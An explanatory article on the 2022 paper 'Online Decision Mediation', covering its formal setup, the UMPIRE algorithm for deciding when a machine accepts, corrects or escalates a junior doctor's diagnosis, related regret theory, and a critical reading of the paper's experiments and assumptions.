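# Online decision mediation: Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar on when a machine should accept, correct or escalate a human decision

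## The problem the paper set in 2022 and where it came from

Online decision mediation (ODM) is a machine learning problem in which a program monitors a fallible person's decisions, one case after another. For each case, the program accepts the decision, proposes a different one, or hands the case to an expert whose time is expensive. It starts with almost no information about the task and can learn only from the expert's answers. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar named the problem and formulated it mathematically in *Online Decision Mediation*, a paper for the 2022 edition of NeurIPS, one of the large yearly machine learning conferences.

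The paper's running example is the early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. A junior doctor sees a patient and has to choose among three classes: cognitively normal, mildly impaired, or at risk of dementia. Junior doctors make mistakes. A senior doctor could examine the patient in full, and the senior doctor's diagnosis is assumed to be correct, but the clinic cannot give everyone a full examination. A machine, the *mediator*, sits between the two doctors. It receives the patient's data and the junior doctor's diagnosis, and it has to respond before the next patient comes in.

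Usually nobody finds out whether the mediator's response was a good one, because no one checks the diagnosis when the mediator accepts the junior doctor's or proposes its own. The correct diagnosis is revealed only when the senior doctor takes the case, and the mediator can then add it to its training data. A request to the senior doctor therefore settles the current case and may also improve the mediator's judgement on later patients. The hard part of the problem is deciding how much that possible improvement is worth to the clinic.

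All three authors worked in applied mathematics at the University of Cambridge, and van der Schaar also held posts at UCLA and the Alan Turing Institute in London. Jarrett was van der Schaar's doctoral student and moved to Google DeepMind full time in April 2023, according to Jarrett's web page (2023).

*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three authors, set out a framework for describing decisions. It starts from a person's observed behaviour and works back to what could have produced it, including biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge of the environment. Such a tool can help a hospital audit how its doctors decide, but it offers little to a doctor who is treating a patient. Other systems make the decision alone, which saves expert time but is hard to reconcile with the view that a person must answer for a diagnosis. Jarrett and colleagues wanted an assistant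 between these extremes that corrects people's mistakes as they happen and uses the expert's time carefully. They also complained that research on clinical machine learning mostly compares computers with clinicians and seldom examines how well the two decide together.

In ODM, the machine checks a person's decisions, whereas "human oversight" of AI usually means a person checking a machine. Results about one arrangement do not necessarily apply to the other.

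### Three older lines of work

A *policy* is a rule that takes a situation and returns a decision, or a probability for each possible decision. The junior doctor has a policy, even though nobody could write it down. *Zero-one loss*, the simplest way to score a decision, is 0 if the decision matches the correct answer and 1 if it does not. *Regret* is the difference between the total loss a learner has incurred so far and the total the best available rule would have incurred over the same period. A learner can make many mistakes and still have low regret if the best rule would have made nearly as many.

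ODM borrows from three established problems. One is learning with rejection, where a classifier may decline to answer. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, assign a penalty of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and a fixed α to an abstention. If the true probability of each class were known, the best rule would be to name the most probable class when its probability is at least 1 − α and otherwise abstain. For two classes, this is Chow's rule, from 1970. In their medical example, α is 0.2, so the classifier gives a diagnosis when it is at least 80% confident and otherwise recommends further tests.

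Learning to defer adds an expert who decides the cases the model passes on. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model that either predicts or defers to the expert, aiming for the pair to do better than either would alone. The model therefore has to adapt to that particular expert. Zero-one loss is very hard to minimise directly because it jumps between two values, so Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smoother loss. They prove that this loss is *consistent*, meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the best rule under the original loss.

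Learning with rejection doesn't fit the clinic because the model learns nothing from the cases it hands over. It is trained on a fixed dataset in which every case is already labelled, and training ends before it defers to anyone. In online versions, the learner improves as cases arrive. But in those that Jarrett and colleagues review, it sees the correct label either every round, whatever it does, or only when it does *not* defer, which is the opposite of the clinic's situation. Work on deferring online has continued since, for instance in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

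Stream-based active learning does link asking with learning. Unlabelled examples arrive one at a time, and the learner decides whether to request a label for each, so it cannot compare a large set of examples and pick the most instructive. The aim is to train a good model with as few labels as possible. Wrong predictions during learning do not count against the learner, although in a clinic they could affect patients. Dual purpose learning, a variant that Amin, DeSalvo and Rostamizadeh introduced in 2021, comes close to ODM because the model abstains from a decision in exactly those cases where it asks the expert. But it is still scored by the trained model's error on the cases it decides itself.

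Active learning also introduces a distinction that the rest of the paper relies on, between *epistemic* and *aleatoric* uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can be reduced with more data. For example, a model that has seen few patients over eighty-five cannot classify them with any confidence. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model gets, because the outcome itself is noisy. The senior doctor may give different diagnoses to two patients with identical records. Either kind is a reason to hand the case over to the doctor, but the model learns much from the answer only when the uncertainty is epistemic. A rule based only on the model's overall confidence cannot distinguish between the two.

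The remaining ancestor is the contextual bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines whose arms pay out at unknown rates. "Contextual" means that the gambler gets some information before each pull. The learner picks an arm, collects a reward, and tries to keep its regret low over the whole run, so it has to balance trying unfamiliar arms against using the ones that have paid well. This objective suits ODM, where losses also count from the first round. However, a bandit learner sees its reward after every pull and has no expert to consult. In ODM the learner gets information only when it makes a request to the expert, so standard bandit methods waste much of their exploration on choices that provide no information.

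A bandit variant called *apple tasting* is closer to the paper's problem. The learner either bites an apple, which incurs a loss and reveals whether the apple is good, or passes it over and learns nothing. As in the clinic, only one of the choices is informative. But biting is both a decision about the apple and the only way to get feedback. The learner can't commit to an answer without checking it, whereas the mediator does so whenever it proposes a diagnosis. The learner also can't defer to an expert.

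Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge these three earlier lines of work and place ODM where they meet. ODM is new in combining three conditions: cases arrive in a stream, the machine learns the correct answer only when it hands a case to the expert (*abstentive feedback*), and every loss counts from the start. Unlike in the older problems, a human also makes a decision before the machine does anything. By the researchers' own account, however, this human is not what makes the problem difficult. If proposing an alternative carries no penalty, the mediator might as well always replace the junior doctor's decision with its own best guess. That leaves only the machine and the expert, and it is still hard to decide when the machine should ask.

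### The formal setup

Time runs in rounds, one patient to a round. In round *t* a patient arrives with data $X_t$ (the *context*), a random draw from a distribution $\rho$ that the mediator has no influence over. Four policies then come into play:

- The human policy $\tilde\pi$ produces $\tilde Y_t$, the junior doctor's diagnosis.
- The expert policy $\pi_*$ produces $Y_t$, the senior doctor's diagnosis. The mathematics treats $Y_t$ as existing in every round, as what the senior doctor *would* say, even when nobody asks.
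- The model policy $\hat\pi$ gives a probability to each possible diagnosis. Write $\hat Y_t$ for the one it rates most probable.
- The mediator policy $\phi$ takes $X_t$ and $\tilde Y_t$ and picks an option $Z_t$: accept (0), intervene (1) or request (2).

The mediator is the pair $(\hat\pi, \phi)$, a model that predicts the expert's decisions and a rule for using those predictions. The final decision is $\tilde Y_t$ if the mediator accepts, $\hat Y_t$ if it intervenes, and $Y_t$ if it requests. When the mediator intervenes, the formalism counts the machine's proposal as the final decision, as though the junior doctor always took the advice.

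Two of the options carry a penalty. Intervening adds $k_{\text{int}}$ for the trouble of making the junior doctor think again, and requesting adds $k_{\text{req}}$ for the senior doctor's time. Both are measured in wrong diagnoses, so a $k_{\text{req}}$ of 0.6 means that calling in the senior doctor is 0.6 times as bad as getting one patient's diagnosis wrong.

The training data after round *t* are

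$$D_t = \{(X_\tau, Y_\tau) : Z_\tau = 2\},$$

that is, the patients and expert diagnoses from those earlier rounds $\tau$ in which the mediator made a request. All other patients leave no trace. The training set is therefore not a fair sample of the people who come to the clinic, since the mediator's own choices shaped it. It also leaves out what the junior doctor said. The model learns to predict the senior doctor and never learns how reliable the junior is, whereas fitting the machine to the strengths of its human partner was the whole idea for Mozannar and Sontag.

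With this in place Jarrett and colleagues define the *system risk* of a round:

$$R_t(\hat\pi,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(0\mid X_t,\tilde Y_t)\,\ell(Y_t,\tilde Y_t)+\phi(1\mid X_t,\tilde Y_t)\big(\ell(Y_t,\hat Y_t)+k_{\text{int}}\big)+\phi(2\mid X_t,\tilde Y_t)\,k_{\text{req}}\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over patients and over the diagnoses both doctors might give, and $\ell$ is the zero-one loss. The factor $\phi(0\mid X_t,\tilde Y_t)$ is the probability that the mediator accepts, given the patient and the junior doctor's answer, and the other two factors are the corresponding probabilities of intervening and requesting. From left to right, the penalty for accepting is 1 if the junior doctor was wrong, the penalty for intervening is $k_{\text{int}}$ plus 1 if the model was wrong, and the penalty for requesting is only $k_{\text{req}}$.

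Ordinary supervised learning would evaluate only the model, by how often $\hat Y$ differs from $Y$ on new cases. System risk evaluates the people and machine together, so it also depends on how the mediator uses the model. A mediocre model can do little harm if the mediator relies on it only where it is strong, and even an excellent model helps little if the mediator overrules correct diagnoses.

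Regret then adds up the shortfall over all rounds so far:

$$\text{Regret}[n]=\sum_{t=0}^{n}\Big(R_t(\hat\pi_t,\phi_t)-R_t(\pi_*,\phi_*)\Big)$$

The subscripts on $\hat\pi_t$ and $\phi_t$ show that the mediator changes as its data grow. The second term is the benchmark, a mediator whose model already equals the expert policy $\pi_*$ and whose rule $\phi_*$ takes the option with the lowest loss in each round. This mediator has nothing left to learn, so it needs to consider only the current patient. The task in ODM is to minimize regret, perhaps without knowing how many patients will come.

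Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Suppose the junior doctor is wrong half the time, the senior doctor is perfectly consistent, $k_{\text{int}}$ is 0.1 and $k_{\text{req}}$ is 0.6. Accepting everything gives an average loss of 0.5 per patient. Requesting every time gives 0.6, so the clinic does better to accept all the junior doctor's decisions than to send every patient to the senior doctor. The benchmark mediator accepts the correct half and corrects the other half at a loss of 0.1 each, for an average of 0.05. Over 200 patients, accepting everything gives a regret of 90 and requesting every time a regret of 110. A mediator that requested for the first 40 patients and predicted the senior doctor perfectly from then on would finish at 22. Real learning is never so clean, but the example shows why a mediator should make its requests early and then stop.

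If the senior doctor is not perfectly consistent, the benchmark does worse too. It will sometimes be wrong, and it may also incur the penalty for a request when a patient's diagnosis is close to unpredictable. Regret therefore excludes losses caused by unavoidable noise.

### The assumptions, and a misprinted cost

The largest assumption is that the expert's answer is correct. The last term of the system risk includes a penalty for asking the expert but none for the expert being wrong. In the Alzheimer's example, the senior doctor's judgment is therefore treated as the truth, and the model would learn any mistake that doctor makes consistently without it counting as a loss.

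Jarrett and colleagues list several more assumptions. All mistakes weigh the same, so telling a patient at risk of dementia that nothing is wrong counts as no worse than calling a healthy patient mildly impaired. Intervening and requesting each have a fixed cost above zero, with intervening the lower of the two, so a senior doctor's twentieth consultation of the day counts the same as the first. The classes are roughly balanced. Decisions come from a finite list, which suits a diagnosis but rules out something like a dose. The mediator begins with one labelled example of each class. For the regret formula, they also assume that the expert policy is among those the model could in principle learn.

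Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar say the assumptions of equally bad mistakes, constant costs and balanced classes are straightforward to relax, and leave that to future work. This seems right for unequal mistakes, at least in principle, since a table of penalties could replace the zero-one loss. Letting the expert be wrong looks much harder, because the mediator has no other source of truth to check the expert against, and they don't include it among the straightforward relaxations.

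They assume nothing about the junior doctor, however. The human policy may be random, and it may drift as the doctor gains experience or gets tired. They can allow this because the model isn't designed to learn the human policy.

One assumption contains what must be a misprint. The paper gives the cost of a request as

$$k_{\text{req}}=\frac{m}{m-1}-\gamma,$$

where *m* is the number of possible decisions and γ is a small positive number. With three diagnoses that comes to just under 1.5. But a wrong diagnosis costs 1, so accepting whatever the junior doctor said can never cost more than 1, even when the diagnosis is certainly wrong. At a price of 1.5 a mediator that weighs only the current patient would never call the senior doctor. Yet the authors say they chose this range so that such a mediator would neither ask all the time nor rule out asking from the start.

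The fraction is almost certainly inverted and should be $(m-1)/m$. Ramaswamy and colleagues explain this limit in work that Jarrett and his co-authors cite, in its later journal version, for the range. If all *m* classes are equally likely, a guess is wrong with probability $(m-1)/m$, so once the cost of abstaining exceeds that, the best classifier never abstains. For three classes the limit is two thirds, and Jarrett and his co-authors used a request cost of 0.6 in their three-class synthetic test, which is two thirds rounded down to one decimal place.

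Even the corrected figure sets a high penalty for consulting the expert. At 0.6, the penalty for calling in the senior doctor is three times as large, relative to that for a wrong diagnosis, as the penalty for abstaining in the medical example of Ramaswamy and colleagues. A clinic that regarded a missed case of dementia as a disaster would set the relative penalty for a second opinion far lower.

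## How the mediator decides: the greedy rule and UMPIRE

The simplest mediator works out the expected cost of each option for the current patient and picks the cheapest. Jarrett and colleagues call this the greedy policy. If the patient's data are $x$, the junior doctor's diagnosis is $\tilde y$, and the model rates $\hat y$ most probable, the three expected costs are

$$\text{accept: } 1-\hat\pi(\tilde y\mid x)\qquad \text{intervene: } 1-\hat\pi(\hat y\mid x)+k_{\text{int}}\qquad \text{request: } k_{\text{req}}$$

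These are the penalties from the system risk, with the model's probabilities in place of the senior doctor's unknown answer. With $k_{\text{int}}$ at 0.1 and $k_{\text{req}}$ at 0.6, the greedy mediator makes a request only if the model gives the junior doctor's diagnosis a probability below 0.4 and its own most likely diagnosis a probability below 0.5.

Once the model matches the senior doctor, no rule does better than the greedy one. Before that, the greedy mediator collects some data without aiming to. It makes a request when the model's probabilities are spread out, and the answer improves the predictions for similar patients.

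The greedy rule can leave the model's confident mistakes uncorrected. Suppose the model has seen few patients over eighty-five and gives one of them a 0.7 probability of being cognitively normal, when the senior doctor would find mild impairment. If the junior doctor also says normal, the mediator accepts the diagnosis, with an expected loss of 0.3. If the junior doctor correctly says impaired, the mediator overrules the diagnosis, with an expected loss of 0.4. Both losses are below the penalty for a request, so the mediator doesn't consult the senior doctor and the model gets no new training data. The mediator will then handle the next patient like this one the same way. Only a request about a sufficiently similar patient can correct the model.

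### Why bandit methods fail and random requests are wasteful

Weighing present losses against learning sounds like a bandit problem. With *m* possible diagnoses, the mediator would have *m* + 2 arms: accept, request, and one for each diagnosis it could propose. Jarrett and colleagues use *partial monitoring*, a framework that separates what a learner earns from what it observes, to explain why this does not work. One matrix gives the reward for every option and every possible correct answer, and a second gives the feedback. Here are both for three diagnoses, when the junior doctor has chosen class 2 and the costs are as above:

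| Option | Reward if the senior doctor would say 1 | … 2 | … 3 | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | −1 | 0 | −1 | none |
| Propose 1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | none |
| Propose 2 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | none |
| Propose 3 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | none |
| Request | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | the correct diagnosis |

The two matrices are identical in a bandit problem, but in ODM four of these five options give no feedback, not even the loss from the choice.

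The usual bandit strategies work poorly because of this. An *ε-greedy* learner takes a random option with some small probability ε. In ODM, most of those random choices risk a worse diagnosis and teach the model nothing. Optimistic strategies score each option by the best reward it could plausibly give, which steers the learner towards options it knows little about. But the cost of a request is known exactly, so optimism raises only the scores of accepting and intervening. An optimistic mediator therefore makes fewer requests than the greedy one, although it should make more.

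Jarrett and colleagues also describe ODM as concretely harder than a contextual bandit, but their matrices show only that it is different. A request reveals the correct diagnosis, and so the reward of all five options, whereas pulling a bandit arm reveals only that arm's reward. They prove no lower bound on regret that would settle which problem is harder. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) rejects the bandit framing of a related problem for a different reason, which is that its guarantees cover both the trained model's accuracy and the number of labels, and a single "best policy" cannot serve as the benchmark for both.

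One fix is to follow the greedy rule but make a request at random with probability ε, so that every exploratory move yields a label. Many of those labels are useless, because random requests fall on familiar patients as often as on puzzling ones, and with a fixed ε the requests never stop. Suppose a perfect mediator at a clinic would lose 0.05 per patient on average. With ε at 10%, random requests add about 0.055 per patient even after the model has nothing left to learn, which comes to a regret of 110 over 2,000 patients.

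### How UMPIRE discounts the cost of a request

UMPIRE, the "uncertainty-modulated policy for intervention and requisition", follows the greedy rule, except that it uses a lower request cost in the comparison when the senior doctor's answer would teach the model a lot. The clinic still incurs the full cost, and the reduction is the most extra cost the policy allows for learning.

The method needs a model that represents its own uncertainty so that it can judge how much it would learn from an answer. A Bayesian model keeps a probability distribution over its parameters *W*, called the *posterior*, instead of a single best setting. Each sample from the posterior is a complete model that fits the data so far. The samples' predictions are nearly the same where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.

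*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is: $H[p]=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. Entropy is 0 when one diagnosis is certain, and for three diagnoses it peaks at log 3, about 1.10 nats, when all are equally likely. The *mutual information* between two unknown quantities is how much learning one reduces the entropy of the other, on average. UMPIRE uses the mutual information between the parameters and the senior doctor's answer.

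Computing this directly would mean retraining the model on every answer the senior doctor might give. But mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the average drop in uncertainty about the *answer* from learning the parameters. With *s* posterior samples $w_1,\dots,w_s$, that is easy to estimate:

$$\hat I = H\Big[\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p(Y_t\mid x_t,w_i)\Big]-\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}H\big[p(Y_t\mid x_t,w_i)\big]$$

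The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the separate predictions. If every sample gives the same even split, the two terms are equal and the difference is 0. The uncertainty is then aleatoric, and another label would not improve the model. If each sample puts nearly all its probability on a different diagnosis, the difference is large and the uncertainty is epistemic.

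Researchers in active learning already used this quantity to choose examples for labelling. Jarrett and colleagues add a way to turn it into a cost. Their Theorem 1 concerns the model's expected error rate $\bar{\mathcal R}$, averaged over the posterior and measured on a scale from −*b* to *b*. It puts a ceiling on how far one more label can lower that rate in expectation:

$$\bar{\mathcal R}(d_{t-1})-\mathbb E\big[\bar{\mathcal R}(D_t)\big]\le g(I),\qquad g(v)=2b\Big(e^{W_0\left(\frac{v-1}{e}\right)+1}-1\Big)$$

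Here *I* is the exact mutual information, and $W_0$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $we^w$. $W_0$ is unrelated to the parameters *W*. The function *g* is 0 at 0 and increases from there.

The proof starts from a standard inequality that limits how far the average of any bounded quantity can move when a posterior shifts. The limit depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new distribution differs from the old. Averaged over the possible answers, this divergence equals the mutual information. The inequality contains a free parameter, and optimizing it introduces the Lambert function.

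The discounted cost is

$$\bar k_{\text{req}}=\big(1-\kappa\, g(\hat I)\big)\,k_{\text{req}}$$

By default κ is 1/*g*(log *m*), so the discount ranges from 0% when the samples agree to 100% when mutual information is at its maximum.

For each patient, UMPIRE takes in the data and the junior doctor's diagnosis, averages the posterior samples' predictions, estimates the mutual information, discounts the request cost and picks the option with the lowest expected cost. If it asks the senior doctor, it then updates the posterior with the answer. The discounts are large early on and shrink as the samples converge, until UMPIRE behaves like the greedy mediator.

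### One patient, worked through

As an invented example, suppose there are only two posterior samples. They give the three diagnoses probabilities of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.30, 0.45, 0.25), which average to (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The junior doctor has picked class 2.

The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.975 nats, and the separate predictions have entropies of 0.613 and 1.067, or 0.840 on average. The mutual information is therefore about 0.135 nats. This reduces the request cost by 31%, from 0.60 to 0.41.

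| Rule | Accept | Intervene | Request | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | intervene |
| UMPIRE | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.41 | request |
| UMPIRE, if both samples equalled the average | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 | intervene |
| Thompson sampling, first sample | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.60 | intervene |
| Thompson sampling, second sample | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | accept |

UMPIRE accepts an extra expected cost of 0.05 on this patient to get the label. If both samples had equalled the average, the greedy costs would be the same, but UMPIRE would learn nothing from a label, so it would intervene, as the greedy rule does. The last two rows show *Thompson sampling*, a popular bandit strategy that draws one sample and acts as if it were true. Whichever sample it draws here, it makes no request, because each is decisive enough on its own and the reason to consult the senior doctor is that the two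 samples differ.

### How well the argument holds up

Theorem 1 only weakly supports the discount, because it puts a ceiling on the improvement from a request, and a high ceiling doesn't mean that the request will help much. The ceiling is also loose. An error rate on a scale from −*b* to *b* cannot fall by more than 2*b*, but *g* exceeds 2*b* once mutual information passes 0.39 nats, and with three diagnoses mutual information can reach 1.10 nats.

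A deeper problem, which the paper does not mention, is that the improvement on the left-hand side is always zero. $\bar{\mathcal R}$ averages the error rates of the individual posterior samples, and the theorem then averages over the model's own predicted answers. By Bayes' rule, averaging the updated beliefs in this way gives back the original beliefs. Suppose the two samples above are equally credible and have true error rates of 20% and 60%, an average of 40%. If the senior doctor says class 1, the first sample gains credibility and the average falls to about 31%. After class 2 it rises to 50%, and after class 3 to about 53%. Weighted by the predicted probabilities of the three answers, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, these figures average 40% again.

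The theorem is true, but it would also hold for any function that is never negative. A useful version would track the error of the *averaged* prediction, which the mediator acts on and can revise after the answer. UMPIRE may still be a good algorithm, but its discount is a heuristic, and the case for it depends on the experiments and on mutual information being a sensible guide.

The default κ further weakens the link to error rates. Dividing by *g*(log *m*) cancels *b*, so the discount depends only on how close mutual information is to its maximum. Because the discount is a percentage, the absolute reduction is larger when the expert costs more, even though the model learns the same amount from the answer. Small differences between samples also have a large effect, since *g* rises like a square root near zero. In the worked example, 0.011 nats would have been enough to change the choice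 to a request.

The formula doesn't include the number of patients still to come. A label obtained early in the run could improve thousands of later diagnoses, while one from the last patient is of no use to the clinic, but both get the same discount if their mutual information is the same. The formula also doesn't include how common similar patients are, so an unusual case that would resolve uncertainty about a rarely used part of the model can get a larger discount than a typical one.

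UMPIRE also never treats the junior doctor's choice as evidence about the right answer. Suppose the junior doctor in the example is right 80% of the time, whatever the correct diagnosis, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Combining the doctor's choice of class 2 with the averaged prediction raises the probability of that class from 0.30 to 0.77. The expected loss from accepting would then be 0.23, and neither intervening nor asking the expert would make much sense. The formalism lets both doctors' diagnoses depend only on the patient's record, so the junior doctor's choice is useful only until the model has learned the expert policy. A real junior doctor may have noticed something that isn't in the record.

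Jarrett and colleagues prove no regret bound for UMPIRE. They argue that the discount vanishes as the model becomes perfect, but it also vanishes if all the posterior samples agree on a wrong answer. UMPIRE then gets stuck as the greedy mediator does. They suggest adding occasional random requests to guarantee that the model keeps learning. Their listing of the algorithm omits this step, and making such requests at a fixed rate would cause regret to grow with every patient again.

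### What later theory proves about learning only from requests

A regret bound for ODM must account for feedback that arrives only when the mediator makes a request. Much recent work on deferral avoids this difficulty. For example, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* proves that regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$ over *T* rounds, or $\sqrt T$ under an extra condition, but its learner receives feedback after every round on whether its action was correct.

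Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that gets information only by querying a mentor. Each round carries some chance of an irreparable mistake, and regret is the gap between the mentor's and the learner's overall chances of avoiding one. They first show that if the learner queries in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret tends to 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action. The learner never queries in most of these sections, so it can only guess there.

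Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. They require that the inputs not be too concentrated and that the set of possible policies have finite *VC dimension*, which measures how many arbitrary patterns the policies can fit. A stricter measure, Littlestone dimension, covers inputs that an adversary picks. They also assume that an action that is safe for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. Their algorithm asks the mentor whenever the current input is far from every earlier query that supports the proposed action. Total regret and the share of rounds with queries then go to zero.

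A drawback of this approach is that it may need many queries. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends it to actions with permanent effects on the environment. Its bound on the number of queries grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ for inputs with *n* dimensions. With 22 measurements per patient and $T = 2{,}000$ patients, that is about 1,700 queries before any constants, so the guarantee would be of little use to a clinic.

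The follow-up also has a result more favorable to random requests. If patients are drawn independently from one population and the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of VC dimension *d*, a learner that queries at random about *k* times in *T* rounds makes an expected number of mistakes at most of order $(T/k)\,d\log k$. This bound carries over to ODM with two possible decisions and a perfectly consistent expert. Each request adds at most $k_{\text{req}}$ to regret and each wrong prediction at most $1+k_{\text{int}}$, so setting *k* near $\sqrt{dT\log T}$ keeps regret to order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$. Purely random requests therefore have a guarantee that UMPIRE lacks, provided their rate is matched to the length of the run.

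Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, study the setting closest to a clinic's. Patients arrive one at a time, and the learner either orders a test that reveals whether the patient is ill or predicts without one. With high probability, the share of wrong predictions must stay below a chosen limit throughout the run. Their algorithm tests whenever a patient's estimated risk is too close to the dividing line, with a margin that allows for errors in its own estimates. It needs only about $\sqrt T$ more tests than an ideal policy that has full information in advance. The proof assumes two outcomes, a logistic model of risk, patient data spread fairly evenly over their range, and that the ideal policy itself tests some fixed share of patients.

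The sharpest bounds come from *To Defer or Not to Defer?* by Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026). A language model answers each query and reports one of *K* confidence levels, and the system either releases the answer or sends the query to human experts, who are always right but may have a backlog. The system learns how accurate each level is only from the queries it sends to the experts. Its algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far, the reverse of bandit optimism, so it keeps consulting the experts until it has good reason to stop. Regret grows as log *T* when every level is either clearly worth trusting or clearly not, and as about $\sqrt{KT}$ otherwise. Saketos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do essentially better. In their tests, a version that used the plain average accuracy failed in the same way as the greedy mediator. After a few lucky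 answers made a level look reliable, the system stopped sending that level's queries to the experts and so never corrected its estimate.

In that system people check a machine, the reverse of ODM. But the mathematics applies to any first decision-maker whose accuracy at each confidence level is unknown but fixed. A junior doctor who reported a confidence level with each diagnosis would fit, as long as their accuracy at each level didn't change with experience or fatigue. The mediator would then learn how much to trust the doctor, which UMPIRE never does.

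## What the 2022 experiments tested and found

UMPIRE has no regret bound, so the case for it is mostly empirical. Jarrett and colleagues tested it on six tasks, two of them medical:

| Task | Measurements per case | Possible decisions | What stands in for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 2 | 3 | a sine function, rounded to a whole number |
| Telescope signals | 11 | 2 | the true label, gamma ray or background |
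| Hand postures | 38 | 5 | the recorded posture |
| Lunar Lander, a computer game | 8 | 4 | a program already trained to play it |
| Alzheimer's disease | 22 | 3 | the diagnosis in a research database |
| Cystic fibrosis | 34 | 3 | a severity grade calculated from lung function |

Each method had ten runs per task. Each run presented 2,000 randomly drawn cases (500 in the synthetic task) one at a time. The penalty for intervening was 0.1 throughout. Every method used a Gaussian process classifier, which predicts from similar labelled cases and becomes less certain where there are few of them. Jarrett and colleagues say that UMPIRE would work with any probabilistic model, including Bayesian neural networks, but they tested it only with Gaussian process classifiers.

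No people took part in the experiments. To simulate the junior doctor, the researchers took the correct answer and altered it at random half the time. The dataset's label stood in for the senior doctor's answer. For cystic fibrosis, that label is calculated from one measure of lung function: "severe" if it is at most 49% of its predicted value, "moderate" from 50% to 79%, and "mild" above that.

Clinicians did make the Alzheimer's diagnoses. According to *Evaluating the Accuracy of Web-Based and In-Clinic Subjective Cognitive Decline Assessments*, they relied on their own judgement and two standard test scores, the Clinical Dementia Rating and the Mini Mental State Exam. Both scores are also among the model's 22 inputs, which probably makes the expert in the experiment easier to predict than a senior doctor who examines the patient in full.

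### The comparison methods

The simplest baselines always accept the human's decision or choose an option at random. A "supervised" baseline chooses between accepting and intervening from the model's output and makes requests at random 10% of the time. The greedy rule represents learning with rejection.

Several methods come from the bandit literature: ε-greedy, two versions of Thompson sampling, and a "pessimistic" method that reverses the usual optimism to make more requests. The ε-request method follows the greedy rule but adds random requests. Bayesian Active Request, adapted from active learning, is more likely to make a request the more the answer is expected to reduce the model's uncertainty.

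The most informative comparison is with *Matched Decaying Request*, which tests whether UMPIRE does well only because it asks the expert more often or earlier. If so, UMPIRE's measure of uncertainty would be unnecessary. Jarrett and colleagues recorded how UMPIRE's requests accumulated over its ten runs. They then added random requests to the greedy rule and tuned the probability of those requests over time until the total number of requests followed the same curve. The two methods therefore ask about equally often at each stage of the run, but the matched method's extra requests fall on random patients. A clinic couldn't use the matched method, because it needs UMPIRE's request curve in advance.

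### Regret and the three kinds of error

UMPIRE had the lowest regret in all six tasks. Regret is the main measure, but the paper presents it only in plots, without totals. It does give counts for three kinds of mediator error:

- An *erroneous acceptance* is a case where the mediator accepts a wrong decision.
- An *excessive intervention* is a case where it intervenes although the benchmark mediator would have accepted or made a request.
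- An *abstention shortfall* is a case where it makes no request although the human and the model are both wrong.

These are the average counts over 2,000 Alzheimer's cases for six of the methods:

| Method | Erroneous acceptances | Excessive interventions | Abstention shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMPIRE | 90 | 130 | 125 |
| Matched Decaying Request | 128 | 211 | 175 |
| Bayesian Active Request | 143 | 351 | 238 |
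| ε-request | 220 | 284 | 265 |
| Thompson sampling | 275 | 603 | 379 |
| Greedy | 305 | 333 | 333 |

The categories overlap, so the counts in a row cannot be added up. The counts also leave out unnecessary requests, so a mediator that sent every patient to the senior doctor would score zero in all three columns. The matched comparison is therefore essential.

On the Alzheimer's data, Matched Decaying Request achieves 82% of UMPIRE's reduction in erroneous acceptances relative to the greedy rule, 60% of its reduction in excessive interventions and 76% of its reduction in abstention shortfalls. Most of UMPIRE's gain on these data therefore comes from making enough requests at the right stages of the run, and the rest from choosing the right patients. Both parts of the gain are due to UMPIRE, because the matched method copied its schedule. On the telescope data, the schedule accounts for only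 about a third of the gain.

UMPIRE has the lowest count for each error in every task. Its narrowest lead over the matched method is in erroneous acceptances for cystic fibrosis, 80 against 93. UMPIRE's three cystic fibrosis counts are 80, 132 and 119 in the table comparing it with other methods, but 70, 120 and 106 in the table comparing it with stripped-down versions of itself. The paper does not explain why, and the matched method's counts are the same in both tables. UMPIRE comes first either way, but small differences on this dataset deserve little weight.

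### Which parts of UMPIRE matter, and when

Each stripped-down version lacks at least one of three features: weighting by cost, deliberate exploration, and use of the model's uncertainty. A version that never makes requests learns nothing beyond its starting examples and makes 706 erroneous acceptances on the Alzheimer's data. Another version ignores costs and makes requests with a probability that rises with UMPIRE's measure of what the model would learn. Its counts of 198, 333 and 265 are all worse than those of the matched method, which factors in costs but chooses its extra requests at random.

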